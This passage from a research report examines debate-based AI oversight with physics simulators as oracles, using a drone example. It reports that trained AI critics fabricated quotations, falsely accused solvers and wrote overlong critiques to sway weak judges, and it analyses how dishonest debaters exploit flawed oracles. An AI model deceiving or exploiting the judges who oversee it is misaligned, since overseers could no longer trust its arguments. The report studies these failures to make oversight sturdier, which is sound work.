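B also gets rewarded for defeating true claims, and a dishonest B can misuse any objection that would help an honest one. For example, if the simulator correctly shows that a drone is safe in open air, B can still object to the time step or complain that nobody has tested this exact route.

| Objection | How B could misuse it | How A could answer |
|---|---|---|
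| The energy does not balance | Leave the motors out of the calculation | Give the full calculation |
| The time step changes the result | Compare the run with one that uses an absurdly long step | Show that shorter and shorter steps give the same result |
| The scenario is outside the tested range | Point to a trivial difference, such as the colour of the building | Explain why the difference does not affect flight |
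| Similar real flights went badly | Pick the worst ten from a long record | Show all comparable flights |

The last trick can be convincing. If a drone really succeeds on 95% of flights and its records contain 100 batches of ten flights, there is a 69% chance that at least one batch has three or more failures. A judge who sees only that batch would have the same evidence as a judge who was honestly shown the flaw near walls.

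How much an objection tells the judge depends on how often B objects when the simulator is right. If the simulator is wrong in a share *p* of disputes, and B objects to a share *h* of the wrong results and a share *f* of the right ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})=\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose the simulator is wrong in 1% of disputes and B objects every time that happens. If B also objects to 1% of correct results, an objection raises the chance that the simulator is wrong from 1% to about 50%. If B objects to every correct result, the chance stays at 1%, so the judge learns nothing from the objection.

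Training pushes B towards objecting every time. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong, and the reward had more influence on its behaviour. The critic learned to point out real gaps, but it also complained about harmless ambiguities in the questions, such as whether numbers had to be real.

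The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge became more reliable and the solver's accuracy came close to its level with the stronger judge. This suggests that A should be able to answer B's objections, although the solver also used its reply to make accusations and shout in capital letters.

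Long objections can also overwhelm a judge. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic learned to write longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they can keep a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also cite a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticism.

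One way to restrict B is to count only objections that pass a test. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) does this with no debate, for a single AI system that assesses computer programs. The system can run code and submit an input it expects the program to fail on. The input counts as a counterexample only if the problem's rules allow it and the program fails on it. If the program produces an answer, the software compares it with the answer from a reference solution.

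A debate could use a similar rule for time steps and energy. If B claims that a shorter step changes the verdict, the judge can rerun the simulation with that step and ignore the objection if the verdict stays the same. But there is no reference solution for airflow near a wall unless someone has measured it. The rule would therefore work best for numerical errors and bugs, which the judge can already expose by recomputing. If it excluded every other objection, B couldn't object to missing physics.

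### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

A different approach gives B a limited power to overrule the oracle without proving that it is wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes this for questions that people get systematically wrong. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it, as A and B do in the drone dispute. With a simulator in place of the human oracle, the rejection rule works like this:

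1. Bob commits to a classifier *R*, which labels every possible question to the simulator with a 0 or a 1.
2. If a question in the debate has the label 0, the simulator's answer stands.
3. If it has the label 1, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.
4. Bob may give the label 1 to at most a share ε of questions from a chosen distribution μ:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x)=1\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

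If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still works if any such share of the answers is wrong. Bob's claims about where the simulator errs don't have to be true, but Alice needs an argument that works even if they are.

The earlier example of 100 drone routes shows which claims can survive. If each route makes up 1% of the questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the simulator on one route.

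| Alice's claim | Is it true? | What Bob can do | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one route has a 96% success rate | No | Overrule the result for the route near buildings | Bob |
| At least one route has a 94% success rate | Yes | Overrule one result, but Alice names another route | Alice |
| The average success rate is at least 90% | Yes | Change one route's rate to zero, which leaves an average of about 94% | Alice |
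| Every route has a success rate of at least 60% | Yes | Change one route's rate to zero | Bob |

The rule blocks A's original exploit, which depended on a single wrong answer. But it also defeats the true claim about every route, because one false answer is enough to overturn that claim. Claims with several independent sources of support hold up best under the rule.

How many questions Bob can reject depends on μ. If μ is the natural distribution, he can reject every question about walls, even if every debate is about walls. If μ is the induced distribution and every debate is about walls, he can reject only one such question in a hundred. Irving says it's unclear what happens when debaters have limited computing power, since Bob could then use only classifiers he can describe efficiently. "Flights within two metres of a wall" is a simple description, but Bob can't protect the judge if he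 doesn't know where the simulator errs.

#### The snapshot version

A complete classifier is too large for Bob to write down, since it needs a label for every possible question. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob instead:

1. The debate starts with the main question.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
3. The judge draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff which he would reject. If he rejects too many, he breaks the rule.
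4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they want to consult the simulator, Cliff first says whether to reject the question. If he does, Bob chooses the answer.

Cliff returns to the same saved state after every question, so he can't change his policy to suit the course of the debate. Alice and Bob both come after the snapshot and can work out what Cliff would do. The sampling takes little compute because it requires no simulated flights. Among 1,000 sample questions, a Cliff who rejects 1% would reject about ten, and one who rejects 3% would reject about thirty.

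Cliff must have thought about many possible questions before the debate begins, which is difficult. Irving considers building the classifier gradually during the debate, but he doesn't know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions for the oracle.

#### Objections in the comments

Wei Dai, a commenter on Irving's post, asked how to choose ε when so many questions for the human oracle have no independent source of correct answers. Irving gave two partial answers. In some cases, larger teams with more time and expertise can produce better answers, and developers who know μ can use these to estimate the error rate. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", since the highest ε at which the system still makes progress may not be safe.

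For a simulator, the first answer is more promising because real flights can supply correct answers. The second could fail badly. If the simulator is wrong about 5% of questions but debates stop working when ε goes above 1%, tuning would yield an ε too small to cover most of the errors.

Wei Dai's other objection was an analogy to an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that one particular program stops, but she can't prove it without the oracle. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can reject all of them and stay far below ε. Alice then loses even if she is right.

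Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and he asked whether Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the main question. Bob does in the snapshot version, because the question comes before the snapshot. Irving's reply in the comments addressed only ε, not the analogy.

The analogy applies to simulators because a leaf claim can be just as narrow. Questions about one building may make up such a small share of ordinary use that Bob can reject all of them, whether or not the simulator is right. To win, Alice would need support from a broader set of questions, such as questions about many similar buildings. If no such support exists, the simulator can't help her establish her claim, even if it is true.

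Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple a way to describe human mistakes. Fatigue may cause mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can cause predictable ones. A simulator's errors also depend on conditions, such as distance from a wall or wind speed. If Bob knows which conditions cause errors, he can reject a well-defined group of questions.

### Debates in which the judge could check facts

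A small experiment in 2026 tested debates in which the judge could check some of the debaters' claims but not all. The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and argued for opposite answers. The judge couldn't read the descriptions. It could only ask another copy of the model whether the text supported a particular statement, and that copy answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

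Each question was debated three times, for a total of 318 debates. The researcher gave each transcript to two judges, one using the same 70B model and one using a weaker 8B model, and varied how many checks the judges could make. The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
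| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made both judges worse. With two checks, the dishonest debater won about 30 debates before the 70B judge, compared with six when the judge had no checks. The smallest increase for the 8B judge could be due to chance. With 20 checks, the dishonest debater won none of the debates, but there were only 39. Even at the 1.9% rate without checks, it would win fewer than one of those on average, so the result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

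The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two main causes of the errors. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the checking model wrongly contradicted a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge checked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text reported the payment and did not mention a dispute, but the checking model returned "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of the argument.

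Both mistakes could occur with a simulator. It could contradict B's true statement about flight near walls, or confirm A's true but irrelevant statement that the drone flies well in open air. The researcher regarded wrong answers from the checking model as partly a fault in the experiment's design, but such answers are the danger a judge faces when relying on a flawed simulator. The debaters had instructions to argue for an answer but no training in exploiting the checks, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the results could become with practice.

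No published debate experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a physics simulator to decide the winner. Kenton and colleagues studied debates about written mathematics. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used detective stories, so both debaters had the same fixed evidence and needed no outside information. Programming debates are closer to simulator debates because running a program can show whether an answer is right, but researchers have mostly used such tests to score the judge afterwards.

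One result from programming suggests that debaters can expose a faulty oracle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that some debate transcripts on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, revealed mismatches between the written task and the tests meant to check it. The paper uses these transcripts to produce a corrected set of tasks. A debater who objects that a drone simulator leaves out the airflow near walls would be doing something similar, but everyone in the programming debates could compare the tests with the written task, whereas the simulator has to be compared with the real air near a building.

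## Checking a result across several simulators

An honest opponent needs information from outside the simulator to expose missing physics, and a second simulator can provide it. The judge runs the same scenario in several simulators (a simulator ensemble) and accepts the claim only if it holds in all of them. To win with a false claim, Debater A must then find a scenario that every simulator gets wrong in A's favour.

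In the drone example, suppose a second simulator includes the sideways pull of a wall and gives a success rate of 72% for the route near buildings, where the first gave 97%. The judge can't tell which figure is right but knows that at least one is wrong, and A's claim of 90% fails. Suppose instead that the second simulator also leaves out the airflow near walls and gives 96%. The agreement between the two simulators then gives the judge unjustified confidence, because the real rate is still 70%.

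### MultiSim

The most detailed tests of this idea come from research on software for self-driving cars. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, which searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails in more than one simulator. They tested three such systems, DAVE-2, ViT and TCP, which steer a car using camera images. Each search used two of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. BeamNG lets the car's body deform, while the other two treat it as rigid.

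The search works like selective breeding:

1. The program generates 20 random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
2. It runs the lane-keeping system on every road in both simulators and records the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. A distance above 2.2 metres is a failure.
3. It scores each road on the distance in each simulator, the difference between those two distances, and how much the road differs from earlier ones. It favours large distances, small differences and unfamiliar roads.
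4. It keeps the best roads, swaps segments between them, makes small random changes and repeats the process for up to six hours.

Because small differences improve the score, the search moves away from roads that cause trouble in only one simulator.

Sorokin and colleagues compared MultiSim with searches in a single simulator and with an earlier method called digital siblings, which Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Two is Better Than One*. To check the results, they reran a selection of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

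| Method | Simulators used in the search | Failures had to recur in | Average share that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-simulator search | One | The two others | 47% |
| Digital siblings | Two, searched separately | The third | 65% |
| MultiSim | Two, searched together | The third | 70% |

The 47% means that over half of the failures found in one simulator did not hold up in the other two. A debater who tries scenarios in one simulator until it finds a useful result is running a similar search, so many of its results might also not hold up in other simulators. But the experiment searched for cars leaving their lanes, not for claims that would win a debate, so the percentage may not apply to debates.

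The three percentages are not directly comparable, because single-simulator failures had to recur in two further simulators and the others in only one. If a failure had the same independent chance of recurring in each, that chance would be

$$\sqrt{0.47}\approx 0.69.$$

On that assumption, about 69% of the failures that a single-simulator search finds and a second simulator reproduces would also recur in the third, close to MultiSim's 70%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from checking failures in a second simulator rather than from favouring agreement during the search.

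The averages also hide large differences between controllers. When MultiSim used BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures it found for DAVE-2 recurred in Udacity, but only about 26% of those for TCP did. When it used BeamNG and Udacity, 55% of the DAVE-2 failures and 80% of the TCP failures recurred in Donkey. A judge therefore can't assume that a pair of simulators that works well for one controller will work well for another.

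Even the 99% may partly reflect a weakness of the third simulator, Udacity. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car steered less sharply there, which could explain why searches in Udacity produced so many failures specific to it. They suggest this also made Udacity look reliable as a final check. Most failures found elsewhere will recur in a simulator where cars fail easily, whether or not a real car would fail. A debater who could choose the second simulator would benefit from picking one biased in its favour.

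In MultiSim, Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure seen consistently in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving system, and they did not test the roads with a real car. On one 70-metre road with three curves, the car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The experiment can't show which result is realistic.

### Digital siblings and a scale-model car

In the digital siblings study, Biagiola and colleagues searched for difficult roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. They reported a failure only when both simulators agreed. They then compared these predictions with a digital twin separate from both simulators. A digital twin is a software copy of a particular vehicle, in this case a one-sixteenth-scale electric car.

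The two simulators together predicted failures in the digital twin better than either did alone. This is encouraging for a judge who has several general-purpose simulators but none built for the drone in dispute. Developing a digital twin is expensive and can take up to five years, according to Biagiola and colleagues. But the twin is also a simulator, so the experiment shows that two general simulators can approximate a more specialised one, not that they can predict what a real car will do.

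### Simulators that change their answer between runs

Two simulators may seem to disagree when one of them gives different results on different runs of the same test. Software engineers call such tests flaky. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 31.3% of their benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in the simulator CARLA, but none were in MetaDrive, another simulator. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky.

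The same random seed should produce the same run, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons why it may not, including physics calculations, image rendering and the timing of concurrent processes. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2025) found that flakiness was common and could significantly change test results. They also trained classifiers that detected flaky tests fairly well from a single run.

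Flakiness is a particular problem for the halving method, in which debaters narrow a disputed simulation to one step. If an honest rerun doesn't reproduce the original states, the debaters can't tell whether a difference comes from a lie or from the software. Repeating a run helps, but not against a debater who can try many scenarios. A scenario that fails half the time has about a 3% chance of failing five runs in a row, so a debater who tried 1,000 such scenarios would find about 31 that seemed to fail reliably.

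### Agreement in easy cases

Simulators can agree on most scenarios and still disagree on the ones that matter in a debate. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. The two agreed on whether the car drove safely in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But nearly all of this agreement was about safe driving, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. These figures imply that when at least one simulator reported a failure, the other agreed less than 10% of the time.

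The researchers also trained a classifier to predict when the simulators would agree, so they could use the fast one in those cases. They later took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed for an emergency-braking task and 16% for a motorway task.

The drone judge could make a similar mistake. Two simulators that both model open air correctly will agree on at least 99% of ordinary questions, but they may still disagree near walls. The judge needs to know how often they agree on the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring. The judge can treat frequent disagreement there as a warning not to trust a result.

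### How much depends on independent errors

Suppose two simulators each give the wrong verdict on 2% of scenarios. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

$$0.02\times 0.02=0.0004,$$

or 0.04% of scenarios. If half of each simulator's errors are shared, both are wrong on about 1%, which is 25 times as many. The difference is even more important when a debater can search for a joint error.

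| Simulators | Relationship between errors | All wrong on | Chance of a joint error in 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 2% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | Independent | 0.04% | 33% |
| Two | Half shared | About 1% | Over 99.9% |
| Three | Independent | 0.0008% | About 0.8% |
| Three | Half shared by all three | About 1% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, where *q* is the share of scenarios on which every simulator is wrong. Like the earlier calculation for 500 scenarios, it ignores clustering.

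If the simulators' errors are independent, each additional simulator makes the debater's search about 50 times as long. A debater would need to try roughly 87,000 scenarios to have an even chance of finding one that three simulators all get wrong. At one scenario per second, that search would take about a day, or about 50 days with a fourth simulator. Adding simulators makes almost no difference if they share errors, because the debater only has to find one of the mistakes they all make.

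Even a weak relationship between errors helps the debater. If two simulators are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2+r\,p(1-p).$$

If two simulators each err in 2% of scenarios, a correlation of only 0.05 between their errors raises the joint error rate from 0.04% to 0.14%. The chance of finding at least one joint error in 1,000 scenarios then rises from 33% to 75%.

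The judge can make joint errors less useful to a debater by comparing the simulators' figures as well as checking whether each one supports the claim. Success rates of 97% and 91% both support a claim of at least 90%, but the six-point difference suggests that one of the simulators is wrong. Independent errors would rarely produce nearly the same wrong figure, but a shared omission easily could, as with the 97% and 96% near walls.

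### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately, running them together and taking the majority result. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing on different inputs.

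Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

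Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and each time, a program from California failed too.

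About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent for these angles, but rounding can make their results differ. More than one programmer also forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone. They also suggested that ordinary testing might remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

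The second explanation could apply to simulators. If developers find bugs by comparing their simulator with others, they will tend to remove the errors the others don't share. The simulators will then agree more often, but they will share a growing proportion of their remaining errors.

The experiment used short programs that students wrote for a single task, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold everywhere. They concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind joint failures.

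### Climate models with common ancestors

Simulators can be even less independent than Knight and Leveson's programs, because their developers often share code. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) notes that climate research centres share some components of their models and write others in similar ways. *ClimateSet* (2023) notes that ACCESS-CM2, for example, uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 models, although it comes from a different institute.

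Researchers have drawn family trees of climate simulators. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) describes an analysis that allowed closely related simulators to have similar errors. In that analysis, the largest source of uncertainty was the error shared by all the simulators.

The range of results from several simulators can understate how uncertain the answer is if the simulators share flaws. In *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, Jewson and Hawkins (2009) conclude that the range from a major collection of climate models most likely understates the real uncertainty, because the models are similar and share defects. Near the drone's wall, a judge who relied on a range of 96% to 97% would estimate an uncertainty of about one point, when the real error is about 27 points.

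Averaging does not remove shared errors either. If *n* simulators have equally large errors, with no average bias and a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent simulators. With a correlation of 0.5, ten simulators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of simulators is worth more than two.

Disease forecasts show how large this loss can be. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a combined COVID-19 forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, while the best single model had 33% less. The combination could have had 97% less error if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar problem among 17 AI models that answer questions about images. Their errors overlapped so much that together the models had the statistical power of fewer than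 three independent voters.

For a debate, the judge should therefore ask what the simulators have in common before counting how many agree. Udacity and Donkey, for instance, both use the Unity game engine. The type of flaw matters too:

| Simulator flaw | When two simulators are likely to share it |
|---|---|
| Bug | They use the same code, or their programmers misunderstood the same thing |
| Numerical error | They use similar methods and time steps |
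| Missing physics | Their developers made the same simplification |
| Wrong parameter | Someone entered the same false value in both |

Repeating a test in a different physics engine can expose a bug in the first one, but it can miss flaws that both engines share. If the judge enters a weight of 1.2 kilograms for a 1.5-kilogram drone, every simulator will model a drone that is too light. Two unrelated programs can also both leave out the airflow near walls because it is difficult to model.

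### Randomised parameters

An easier way to get many simulators is to run one program with many different parameter values. In the drone dispute, the judge could draw the drone's weight, its drag and the strength of the gusts at random from plausible ranges. Robotics researchers use the same technique, called domain randomisation, to train controllers that don't depend on a single set of values.

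Randomisation helps when the dispute depends on a parameter. Suppose A proposes a weight of 1.2 kilograms because the drone passes the test at that weight. If the drone fails at many weights between 1.1 and 1.6 kilograms, the judge can see that the verdict depends on the weight and can weigh the drone.

But all these versions use the same model, so randomisation can't supply missing physics. In simplified form, the simulator adds up the forces on the drone:

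$$F=F_{\text{rotors}}(\theta)+F_{\text{gravity}}(\theta)+F_{\text{drag}}(\theta).$$

Here θ stands for the randomised parameters. The formula has no term for the wall's effect on the air, so changing θ does not add one. A thousand versions might give success rates between 94% and 98% near walls, all well above the real 70%. The judge would see a thousand confirmations that all came from the same incomplete model.

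An engineer could add a random sideways push to represent effects that the model leaves out. This might lower the success rate near walls to a more realistic level, but the engineer would have to guess how strong the push should be. If it were equally strong everywhere, it would also make the simulated success rate too low in open air. The engineer would have to know about the missing effect already to make the push depend on the distance to a wall.

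### Rules for combining the answers

When simulators disagree, the judge needs a rule for reaching a verdict. There are three simple options:

- Majority: the judge follows the answer that most simulators support.
- Worst case: the judge accepts a claim only if it passes in the simulator least favourable to it.
- Abstention: the judge gives no verdict unless all the simulators agree.

Sorokin and colleagues recommend an odd number of simulators so that they can reach a consensus, but a majority vote can reject the best answer. If two drone simulators leave out the airflow near walls and give 97% and 96%, they outvote a third that includes it and gives 72%. A judge who knew that the first two shared a wind model could count them as one vote. The vote would then be tied, which would at least show that the answer is in doubt.

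Engineers have used disagreement between programs as a warning in real systems. Knight and Leveson describe a control system on the Airbus A310 that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could still fly and land safely with backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

These rules work because disconnecting the system or stopping a train is usually safe. Refusing to approve a new drone route may be equally safe, but other disputes have no harmless default. Wrongly grounding a drone that delivers urgent medicine could hurt someone, and so could wrongly letting it fly.

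The next table compares the rules for three simulators that each have an independent 2% chance of giving the wrong verdict on a scenario. The first two result columns describe a single scenario that nobody has chosen for its errors. In the third, a dishonest A tries 1,000 false claims to find one that passes. In the last, A truthfully claims that a drone meets its target on all 50 routes, and a dishonest B tries to block the claim by disputing the route that suits B best.

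| Rule | False claim accepted | True claim not accepted | A finds a false claim that passes | B blocks the true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.12% | 0.12% | 69% | 6% |
| Worst case | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 95% |
| Abstention | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 0.8% | 95% |

Majority voting makes true claims hard to block but leaves the judge vulnerable to a debater who searches for simulator errors. The two stricter rules protect better against such a search but make true claims easier to block. If any simulator wrongly rejects A's claim, A loses under the worst-case rule, and the judge usually gives no verdict under abstention. If the simulators share errors, a dishonest A does much better under every rule than the table shows.

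Abstention also changes the debaters' incentives. Suppose the winner scores 1, the loser scores -1, and both score 0 if there is no verdict. A debater that is likely to lose then does better by making the simulators disagree, so training would reward this tactic in whichever debater has the weaker case.

Disagreements between simulators aren't hard to find. To train a classifier that predicts them from the shape of a road, Sorokin and colleagues ran a version of MultiSim that looked for roads with very different results in BeamNG and Donkey. This search and ordinary runs together produced 572 disagreements for DAVE-2 alone, and the trained classifier predicted disagreements fairly well. The predicted disagreements for DAVE-2 lay between the roads on which the car passed and those on which it failed.

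Claims are therefore likely to be easiest to block when the true value is close to the claimed threshold. If the drone's real success rate is 91% and A truthfully claims at least 90%, an error of two points in one simulator is enough to make the simulators disagree. If A claims only 80%, B needs an error of more than 11 points. An honest A can protect itself by claiming less, but only if the weaker claim still answers the operator's question.

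The judge can also limit blocking by choosing the wind and other free parameters, so that B can't search for a setting that makes the simulators disagree. Real measurements could be used to settle any disagreement, which would give a debater little reason to cause one except delay. None of these measures helps when all the simulators give the same wrong answer, because the judge then sees no disagreement to investigate.

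## Checking simulators against real measurements

If simulators share a mistake, comparing them with one another won't reveal it, but comparing them with measurements of a real drone flying past a wall can. Before any debates, engineers can use real measurements to estimate how far off the simulator is. Once debates are under way, the judge can audit the simulator by ordering real tests of a random share of the disputes that the simulator was used to decide.

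### A term for the simulator's error

Engineers usually fit a simulator to reality by adjusting its parameters until its output matches their measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), added a term for the error that remains even with the best parameters. Each measurement *z* is then

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here *x* represents the conditions, such as the distance from a wall, θ the parameters, such as the drone's mass, η the simulator's output, and ε the measurement noise. The new term, δ, is the discrepancy between the simulator and the world. Leaving it out means assuming that some choice of parameters makes the simulator exactly right. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) calls this framework perhaps the most widely cited explicit treatment of model error.

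In the drone example, δ is zero in open air and −27 percentage points near walls. The engineers don't know this in advance, so they have to estimate δ from real flights. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown curve in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Suppose engineers have measured the discrepancy precisely at one distance from a wall, *x*₀, and found the value *d*. At another distance *x*, the model's best estimate and its standard deviation are

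$$\rho\,d\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\qquad \rho=e^{-(x-x_0)^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

The engineers choose σ, the size of error they expect before measuring, and ℓ, the distance over which they expect the error to change. Suppose σ is 10 points and ℓ is 2 metres. If they measure only at five metres from a wall and find no discrepancy, the estimated error at one metre is also zero, but its standard deviation is 9.9 points, almost the same as before they measured. The judge still has little more than the simulator's 97% and the engineers' original guess about its accuracy. If they instead measure at 1.5 metres and find an error of −25 points, the estimate for one metre is about −24 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The judge would then expect a success rate of about 73%, close to the real 70%.

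Which conditions are measured therefore matters more than how many measurements are taken. Real data can improve a simulator a great deal, as it did in the navigation study, but the improvement may not extend to conditions nobody measured.

### Confident but wrong parameters

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed what can happen when engineers ignore the discrepancy. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, explains their example, an imaginary machine that turns effort *x* into work. The simulator assumes that work is β*x*, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to

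$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

O'Hagan fitted β to noisy measurements of the real machine at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The true value of β is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than six with 91. More data makes the wrong estimate look more certain, because β has to compensate for the friction missing from the simulator.

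Predictions outside the measured range can be much worse. At an effort of 20, the fitted simulator predicts 11.3 units of work, but the real machine produces 6.5. In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools. A simplified simulator fitted only to the early measurements predicts a peak 19.4 degrees above the starting temperature, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2 degrees above it.

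A debater could exploit this by choosing which measurements to use. Even with unlimited data, the estimate of β is 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6. In the drone dispute, A could propose fitting the drone's drag to a favourable set of flight records and then present the result as a precise measurement.

Including the discrepancy term helps only partly. O'Hagan reports that the estimate of β becomes less certain and no longer gets worse with more data, but it still misses the true value. Predictions within the measured range are good and improve with more data, but predictions outside it can still fail because the data contain no information about the discrepancy there. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) likewise describes the method as unstable for finding parameters but more robust for predicting the physical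 response.

For any value of β, some discrepancy curve makes the total match reality perfectly, so measurements alone can't separate β from the discrepancy. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they supplied realistic information about the discrepancy. For the machine, this could be that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) also concludes from their example that the bias shrinks only if one knows the form of the discrepancy beforehand. An engineer who knew that walls disturb the air could build this into δ, but without that knowledge would get a confident answer from open-air data that left the effect out.

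### What NASA's standard requires

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is one attempt to show decision makers this kind of evidence. Its 43 requirements specify what engineers must do and report, but let them choose the methods. A programme may adapt the requirements if NASA's technical authority approves. The 2024 revision added a requirement to track a model's defects and another to assess risk. The FDA's medical-device guidance also uses a risk-informed framework for judging physics-based models.

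NASA's standard assesses the quality of a model separately from the quality of a particular result. Each assessment has several factors, some of which apply directly to the drone dispute.

| Assessment | Factor | What it could cover in the drone dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Data pedigree | Where the thrust and drag measurements came from |
| Model | Verification | Whether the program solves its equations correctly |
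| Model | Validation | How simulated flights compare with real ones |
| Result | Use | Whether this route is a suitable use of the simulator |
| Result | Input pedigree | Who supplied the wind and weight |
| Result | Uncertainty | How far the 97% could be off |
| Result | Robustness | Whether small changes in the inputs alter the verdict |

Under NASA-STD-7009B, validation scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a 4 requires all the model's outputs to compare favourably with data from the real system across its full operation. A drone simulator could not score 4 without data from real flights near walls if its developers counted such flights as part of the drone's operation. If they didn't, the simulator could still score well, and only the assessment of the particular result could expose the problem.

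ESRD, a simulation software company, describes the scores as ordinal ratings of how mature a process is, so a 4 is better than a 2, but neither gives the probability that a verdict is wrong. The assessments also depend on the uses that the assessors had in mind, and trained debaters may use a simulator in ways that nobody anticipated. A published list of known defects would help both A and B find them.

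### How many tests, and of what

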